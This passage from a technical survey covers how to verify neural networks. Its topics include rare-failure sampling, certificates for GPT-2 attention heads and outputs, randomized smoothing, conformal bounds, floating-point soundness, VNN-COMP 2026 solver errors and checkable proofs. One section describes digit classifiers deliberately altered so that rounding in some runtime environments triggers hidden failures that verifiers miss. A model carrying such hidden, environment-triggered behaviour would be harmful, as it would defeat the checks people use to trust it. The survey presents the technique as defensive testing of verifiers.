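Several methods reduce the number of samples for rare failures, but each needs an extra assumption.

**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for the change. Suppose a network fails when a normally distributed input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. If we move the mean to 4.75, half the samples are failures, and we need about 2,100 samples to estimate the failure rate to within 10% of its true value, instead of 380 million. But we have to know where the failures are. If the network also fails below −4.5, we will almost never sample that region, so the estimate will be less than a quarter of the true rate, and we won't be able to detect the error from the samples.

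**Multilevel splitting** approaches the failures in stages. It needs a score that measures how close an input is to failing, such as the margin between the top two labels:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 with the smallest margins.
2. Copy these and change the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that raises the margin above the current limit, until there are 1,000 inputs again.
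3. Repeat until a substantial share of the inputs fail.

Each round reaches an event about ten times rarer than the last, so six rounds reach a rate of one in a million. The method assumes that the margin shrinks gradually on the way to a failure, and that the random steps explore all of each level. The margin does not shrink gradually on the way to a trigger that works on a single image, so splitting is no more likely than ordinary sampling to find it.

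**Low-probability estimation** means estimating rates too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Besides importance sampling, it includes methods that fit a distribution to the network's internal values or scores and extrapolate. If the margin has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, it falls below 0 about three times in ten million under a normal distribution, and about four times in ten thousand under a Laplace distribution. The two distributions can be hard to tell apart near the mean, but their estimates of this probability differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

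Bounds can also make sampling more efficient without any assumption about where the failures are. Mangal, Nori and Orso proposed this combination in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, a short position paper without experiments. They argue that symbolic analysis can make many of the samples unnecessary.

In Example 2, the first few cuts in the earlier count left only the unit square undecided, which is a sixteenth of the domain. To estimate the positive share of the whole domain to within 0.01, we therefore need the positive share of the unit square only to within 0.16, which takes 73 samples instead of 18,450. The reduction is much smaller when bounds can settle only a little of the domain, as often happens with images.

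### How far a certificate is from the truth

Using bounds without complete search leaves some queries undecided. Tumlin and colleagues ran both exact and approximate analysis on the same queries in NNV3, with a limit of 900 seconds each.

| Queries | Analysis | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 s |
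| ACAS Xu, property 3 | approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 | exact | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 83.99 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 | approximate | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 s |
| Reinforcement learning | exact | 32 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 5.36 s |
| Reinforcement learning | approximate | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 s |

The approximate analysis proved at least as many properties in every row, because the exact analysis often ran out of time. The mean times seem to leave out the queries that timed out, so the real difference in running time is larger. The exact analysis found only one more violation. Faster complete tools solved every ACAS Xu query in the 2026 competition, so these results are not evidence that complete search is useless.

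An "unknown" answer is hard to interpret because the network may be fragile or the bounds may be loose. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies this problem for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The goal is to bound how far a head's output can move in a chosen direction when its inputs change slightly. If the query, the vector that determines where the head attends, stays fixed, a program can compute the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens.

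For small changes of size ρ, the error of Ataei's certificate is guaranteed to be at most proportional to ρ², while the output moves by an amount proportional to ρ. Halving the change therefore roughly halves the error relative to the movement. On all 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 small, the certificate was tighter than linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Failing to prove robustness with the older bounds was therefore weak evidence that a head was fragile. The guarantee covers one head at a time, and errors may build up across layers.

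Without such a guarantee, we can run an attack alongside the verifier. The true value then lies between the worst case the attack finds and the limit the verifier proves. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does this for the sparse networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to make its internal features readable. It measures how far a substitute's output can differ from the original part's when words in the input are swapped for synonyms. On GPT-2, both the verified limit and the largest difference the attacks found rose in later layers. The substitutes are therefore less accurate there, which the verified limit alone could not have shown.

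After the researchers retrained one substitute with verification in mind, its verified limit fell by about 90%. But the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features on an original sentence that they stayed in the top 20 under every allowed change. Attacks alone would have given only an upper limit on the number that stayed.

Exact search closes the gap between the robustness that incomplete methods can prove and the robustness that attacks suggest. On one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues found a label-changing perturbation of at most 0.1 per pixel for 4.38% of test images and proved that the rest had none. Across their networks, the search found more counterexamples than a strong gradient attack and proved more images robust than earlier incomplete methods. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the share that are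 robust.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without analysing the network's weights. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If f gives the top label with probability at least p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, then g keeps that label for every change to x with a Euclidean length below

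σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The theorem covers every change within the radius, including one an attacker chooses. Only p comes from sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which we set in advance. More samples help little once nearly all the noisy copies agree. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can claim a radius of about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence. A million copies raise this only to about 4.35σ.

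The guarantee applies to g, not f. If f mislabels a tiny region around x, most noisy copies of x fall outside that region and determine g's label, so g can be certifiably robust where f is wrong. To use the guarantee, engineers have to deploy g and run the network many times for each decision. More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the inputs harder to recognise.

The norm matters too. In a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, a Euclidean radius of 0.58 covers all changes of up to about 0.0105 per value, or 2.7/255, which is similar to the 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier. The smoothing certificate can also cover a large change to a few pixels, as long as the change's Euclidean length is within the radius. For text, researchers use other kinds of randomness, such as masking words.

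### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a set of random calibration inputs to put a limit on future errors. Tumlin and colleagues applied it to TinyYOLO, an object detector that is too large for their exact analysis. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train a simpler surrogate model to approximate the detector on the input domain.
2. Run both on 9,230 random inputs and record the surrogate's errors.
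3. Compute the set of outputs the surrogate can produce, and enlarge it by a margin based on the largest errors.
4. Check whether the enlarged set contains any unsafe output.

With 99.9% confidence over the choice of calibration inputs, the set contains the detector's output for at least 99.9% of new inputs from the same distribution. The sample size of 9,230 is consistent with this guarantee, because if more than one input in a thousand exceeded the margin, the chance of seeing at most one such input in the sample would be about 0.1%. The tool classified all three tested properties as satisfied, taking about two minutes for each.

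The set may omit the outputs of one input in a thousand, and all of those could be unsafe, so this is not a proof. For a single property, plain sampling gives the same assurance with less work, because it doesn't require training a surrogate. If 6,905 random inputs all satisfy the property, we can be 99.9% confident that fewer than one in a thousand violate it. The conformal method is more useful when we want to check the same set of outputs against several properties or use it in later analysis. Both guarantees cover only random inputs from the chosen distribution, so an attacker can still search for the exceptions.

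### How large the networks can be

Since difficulty depends on the input domain as well as on network size, the table lists both.

| Method | Large example | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | digit classifier with 256 binary inputs | all 2^256 images |
| Complete verification | VGGNet16, 138 million parameters | small changes to one photograph |
| Complete verification | vision transformers, about 75,000 parameters | small changes to one image |
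| Verification of separate parts | attention heads of GPT-2; substitutes for parts of Llama 3.2 1B | small sets of values inside the model |
| Bounds with a sampled error term | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | small changes to one prompt's embeddings |
| Sampling and attacks | any model that engineers can run | any distribution they can sample |

Memory limits bound-based methods. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried to ease this limit in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* by splitting a network's weights across two GPUs, as developers do when they train large models. One scheme splits both the storage and the calculation. It halved the peak memory for a network with about a billion weights in its hidden layer, but its bounds became much looser in networks with more layers. The other scheme splits only the storage. It gave exactly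 the same bounds as a single GPU and saved 34–39% of the peak memory on wide networks.

Neither scheme removes the main obstacle for complete verification, which is the memory needed for adjustable slopes. During branch and bound, the verifier stores a separate set of slopes for every subproblem. For a small digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so splitting the weights saved no memory. The largest convolutional network in the study had about 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes, and the study's vision transformer had only 75,000 parameters.

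For whole language models, certificates so far depend partly on sampling. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when every coordinate of the input embeddings may change slightly. It approximates the model by a linear function around the prompt and adds a margin for the approximation error. It also compares the certificates with random sampling and attacks on 50 prompts.

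| Largest change per coordinate | Certified | Survived sampling and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The changes are small. On a related model, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 were 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certificates are also weaker than proofs, because the error margin is estimated from sampled inputs and then multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified two cases in which an attack then changed the token. When Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, the attacks no longer broke any certificate, but this doesn't rule out failures that those attacks missed.

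A mathematical bound on the error would make the certificates sound, but it is very loose. On a small four-layer transformer, it was 75 to 2,000 times larger than the sampled margin. Ladner and Althoff's method also falls short of a sound result for the whole model. Their proofs for each layer cover a set built from sampled inputs, and these sets are still too small to link the layers into a single proof. On layer 6 of GPT-2, the set was about five times too small.

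Exact reasoning about a language model's outputs is easier for one fixed input. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies it to a GPT-2 model that turns the description of a part into a plan, which is a sequence of operations. The model gives a probability for each possible next step, so its outputs form a tree. Suppose a program has explored branches with a total probability of 0.97, and those that end in a correct plan add up to 0.90. The probability of a correct plan must then lie between 0.90 and 0.93. Exploring more branches narrows the interval. The result doesn't show how the model handles even a slightly different description.

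### Choosing a method

Which method to use depends mostly on how common failures are and whether a single one matters. It usually makes sense to start with sampling and attacks, because they are fast and any violation they find is real. If they find none, the next step is to compute bounds, and then to run a complete search on the queries the bounds leave undecided.

| Question | Suitable method | What the answer guarantees |
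|---|---|---|
| How often does a common failure occur? | random sampling | a rate within a stated error, with a confidence level |
| How often does a rare failure occur? | exact or approximate counting on small networks; importance sampling if we know where the failures are | a certain or probable range; importance sampling can miss whole areas |
| Does a failure exist near this input? | attack, then bounds, then complete search | a counterexample or a proof, unless time runs out |
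| Can we make a large classifier robust? | randomized smoothing | robustness of the smoothed classifier, with high confidence |
| Do two networks agree on every input in a domain? | equivalence query | a proof or a disagreement, unless time runs out |
| Does a very large model usually behave as required? | sampling or conformal prediction | a limit on the failure rate for one distribution |

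## Whether an exact answer holds for the running program

An exact answer is about the mathematical network, but the program that runs it usually computes in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. A property proved of the network can therefore fail in the running program. It can also fail because the solver's answer was wrong, since the solver is a large program that may contain bugs and may also compute in floating point.

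### Rounding and the order of additions

Single-precision floating-point numbers have 24 significant binary digits, and double-precision numbers have 53. Just above 2^24 = 16,777,216, single precision can represent only even integers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore rounds back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Double precision gives 1 in both orders.

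Rounding can flip a label near a decision boundary. Example 2 was f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1, with a positive label when f is at least 0. Let x1 be 2^−25 and x2 be 1 − 2^−24, the largest single-precision number below 1. The true value of f is −2^−25, so the correct label is negative. If a program adds x1 and x2 first, the sum is exactly halfway between x2 and 1. The standard rule rounds it to 1, so the program computes f as 0 and gives a positive label. Subtracting 1 from x2 first causes no rounding error and gives the correct label.

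Engineers rarely choose this order. *No Soundness in the Real World* explains that it depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and that on parallel hardware it can vary between runs.

Rounding can also change the general shape of a function. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. That study tests software verifiers, which analyse the program's code, including its number types. Earlier attempts to use them on neural networks had mixed results.

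### Verified networks that misbehave

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found concrete inputs showing that two verifiers were unsound. Zombori and colleagues (2021) targeted the solver's own arithmetic with a network that causes numerical errors in optimisation-based verifiers.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that a network's behaviour can depend almost entirely on the environment it runs in. They altered a digit classifier so that its accuracy was 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. They ran ten verifier set-ups on the altered networks to see which detected the hidden behaviour.

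| What the behaviour depends on | Environments with 0.11% accuracy | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| number precision | one of two | 10 of 10 |
| order of additions, easiest case | five of eight | 0 of 10 |
| order of additions, harder case | one of eight | 6 of 10 |
| order of additions, hardest case | none of eight | 10 of 10 |

In the easiest case, the same network on the same graphics processor and library got nearly every digit wrong when it processed images one at a time, but nearly every digit right in batches of ten. In the hardest case, the network never misbehaved in the tests, but some permissible orders of addition would make it do so. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still analyse the real-valued network instead of the deployed one.

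These networks were deliberately altered, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested three ordinary image classifiers using a formally verified certifier that computes exactly. In single precision, a search found false robustness certificates only for tiny input changes, with Euclidean lengths between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. With 16-bit numbers, the lengths rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the lengths normally used for these classifiers, from 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no false certificate for any test image.

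Murray then altered the weights of the digit classifier to magnify its rounding errors by a factor of about a million. Its accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, the search found an image within the certified distance that the program labels differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers gave 204 and 370 false certificates.

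For ordinary networks, then, rounding seems to matter mainly when the worst case is almost at the boundary. This certifier also underestimates robustness, which leaves some slack for rounding errors. A complete verifier has less slack because it can prove properties right up to the boundary.

### Allowing for rounding

Murray addresses this by bounding the rounding error and requiring a larger margin. The original certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin between two labels can change as the input changes. It certifies an input if the margin exceeds L·ε, where ε is the allowed change. Suppose rounding changes the computed margin by at most δ anywhere within ε of the input. The computed margins at the original input and at a nearby one can each be off by up to δ, so a computed margin above L·ε + 2δ is enough.

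At (1, 1) in Example 2, f is 1. With L = √2 and ε = 0.5, the certificate requires f to be at least about 0.71, which leaves a margin of about 0.29 for rounding error. The single-precision error in f is less than a millionth.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and it took milliseconds per input. The stricter requirement had little effect on the share of images both certified and correctly labelled, except on CIFAR-10, where the share fell. Measuring the network's behaviour in higher precision before deployment recovered most of that loss. The theory has machine-checked proofs, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

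A solver query can include a similar allowance. To prove that the label in Example 2 stays negative, we search for an input with f ≥ −δ instead of f ≥ 0. When both inputs are at most 0.4, f never exceeds −0.2, so the proof succeeds for any δ below 0.2. If the inputs can go up to 0.4999999, f can reach −0.0000002, and rounding error could take up most of that margin.

It is hard to find a valid δ for the real environment. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds cover the program's output if they use the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as the program. If the program may use any order, bounds computed for one order can miss an output that another produces. Declaring a number type such as float32 in a VNN-LIB query therefore solves only part of the problem. The formal meaning of the network file, which Roy and colleagues leave to a separate "network theory", would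 also have to specify the order or allow for every possible one.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because sums of whole numbers are the same in any order, as long as none is too large for the number format. Evaluating the rounded neuron from Example 1, A + B − C ≥ 1, requires no further rounding. If a binarized network has real-valued rescaling steps, the program should use the whole-number thresholds from the solver's encoding, because computing the original steps in floating point could give a different result at a threshold.

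Quantised networks do round, but when they use fixed-point numbers, a solver can encode the rounding rule exactly, as VerQ2 does when it counts inputs. Quantising a trained network changes the function it computes, so the proof has to be about the quantised version.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The solver can also make errors of its own. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results and missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026.

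| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest across many benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. The counterexample errors are much less dangerous because they are easy to detect. Agate was an early-stage tool, and a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples made them invalid. NeuralSAT and nnenum are established tools, so their totals are more worrying, although nearly all their errors came from a single benchmark.

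The five tools without a recorded error include PyRAT and Vibecheck, but this is weak evidence that they are sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and can report a property as proved if it finds no violation. These results are unsound by its own description, but the competition credited it with 204 proofs and penalized only two of its answers. When the true answer is unknown, a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

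### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be counted as correct. Suppose the property is that Example 2 has a negative label whenever both inputs are at most 0.49996. This is true, because f never exceeds −0.00008 on those inputs. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, however, a tool could submit (0.50006, 0.50006) as a counterexample, because f is 0.00012 there.

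Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification with no tolerance, so this point no longer counts. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and ignore any output the tool reports. If the computed output also meets the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and the organisers can use it to penalize tools that reported the property as proved.

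If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the result is classed separately as "correct with tolerance". It earns full points but can't be used against another tool's proof. In the example, a tool that submits (0.49996, 0.49996) and a tool that proves the property would both get full points, although only the second is right. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds its results, so a borderline case could be classified differently on another platform.

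### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks test whether verifiers are correct on queries whose answers the designers know in advance. SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. As in the hardness proofs, a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Four tools solved all 100 instances. Agate made 42 errors, SuperSimple made 14, and CORA made one.

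SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 instances on two image-sized networks, some with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. SuperSimple, which relies on such an attack, found none of these counterexamples, and PyRAT found seven. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, found 45 and proved 14 properties. Its answer on the remaining instance was wrong, its only recorded error. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. Vibecheck made no errors but left seven instances unsolved.

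Planted cases can reveal that a verifier is unsound, but passing them doesn't guarantee that its next proof is correct.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A more direct solution is for the solver to supply a proof with each "unsatisfiable" answer. Marabou's certificates contain a tree of case splits and a list of multipliers for each final case. For example, suppose the property to be proved is that the retrained version of Example 2, g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(0.95·x2) − 1, has a negative label when both inputs are at most 0.4. The solver assumes that g is at least 0 and derives a contradiction in every case.

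| Neurons on | Inequalities and their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 × (x1 ≤ 0.4), 0.95 × (x2 ≤ 0.4), 1 × (1 ≤ x1 + 0.95·x2) | 1 ≤ 0.78 |
| first only | 1 × (x1 ≤ 0.4), 1 × (1 ≤ x1) | 1 ≤ 0.4 |
| second only | 0.95 × (x2 ≤ 0.4), 1 × (1 ≤ 0.95·x2) | 1 ≤ 0.38 |
| neither | 1 × (1 ≤ 0) | 1 ≤ 0 |

The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers. The checker first confirms that the tree covers both states of every neuron it splits on. For each final case, it then confirms that no multiplier for an inequality is negative, that all the variables cancel, and that the remaining statement, which contains only numbers, is false. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes these three conditions in matrix form.

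If a case fails, the user gets a warning. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced these certificates, suggests passing that case to an SMT solver with sound arithmetic and inserting the solver's proof into the tree.

Real certificates also contain lemmas, which are bounds the solver derives while it runs. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its weighted sum must also be at most 5. This step relies on the definition of the ReLU as well as on linear inequalities, so the checker needs a separate rule for it.

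Marabou normally stores every lemma, including those the proof never uses. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. They also remove lemmas that tighten a bound more than the contradiction requires. The table gives average results before and after minimization, where a proof's size is its number of lemmas and final cases.

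| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 s | 8 s |
| CORA (digits) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

On these benchmarks, the extra analysis made verification 8–10% slower. Before the reduction, checking a CORA proof took longer on average than the 1,278 seconds it took to solve a query.

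Memory was the more serious limit. On ACAS Xu, the original method exceeded its 16-gigabyte memory limit on 57 of 180 queries. With only the first step, deleting lemmas the proof doesn't depend on, no query ran out of memory, and the number of proved properties rose from 82 to 107. But 29 queries still reached the five-hour time limit. Competition tools that don't produce proofs solve every ACAS Xu query far faster. Part of the gap comes from faster methods and hardware, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that producing proofs also requires switching off any optimisation that the proof format doesn't support.

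### Checking the checker

The checker has to be reliable too, but rounding could affect Marabou's own, which is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes a replacement written in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. On average, it takes 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou's original verification and checking.

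*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, makes certificates smaller by storing only the case splits. The checker rebuilds the linear constraints for each final case and uses Gurobi to confirm that they have no solution. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, and it can check proofs from different tools that split on neurons. In tests on 400 problems, it was much faster than earlier checkers. But users still have to trust Gurobi, a large program that computes in floating point.

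Other designs keep the arithmetic exact or move the checking into a proof assistant. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates whose numbers are fractions, so a checker can use exact arithmetic to validate the output of an untrusted solver. In *TorchLean* (2026), external solvers supply the certificates, and the proof assistant Lean recalculates each step on the same description of the network that the system uses to run it.

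A checked certificate for the real-valued network removes the need to trust the solver, even when no other tool has found a counterexample. It still needs an allowance for rounding before it applies to the running program. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.
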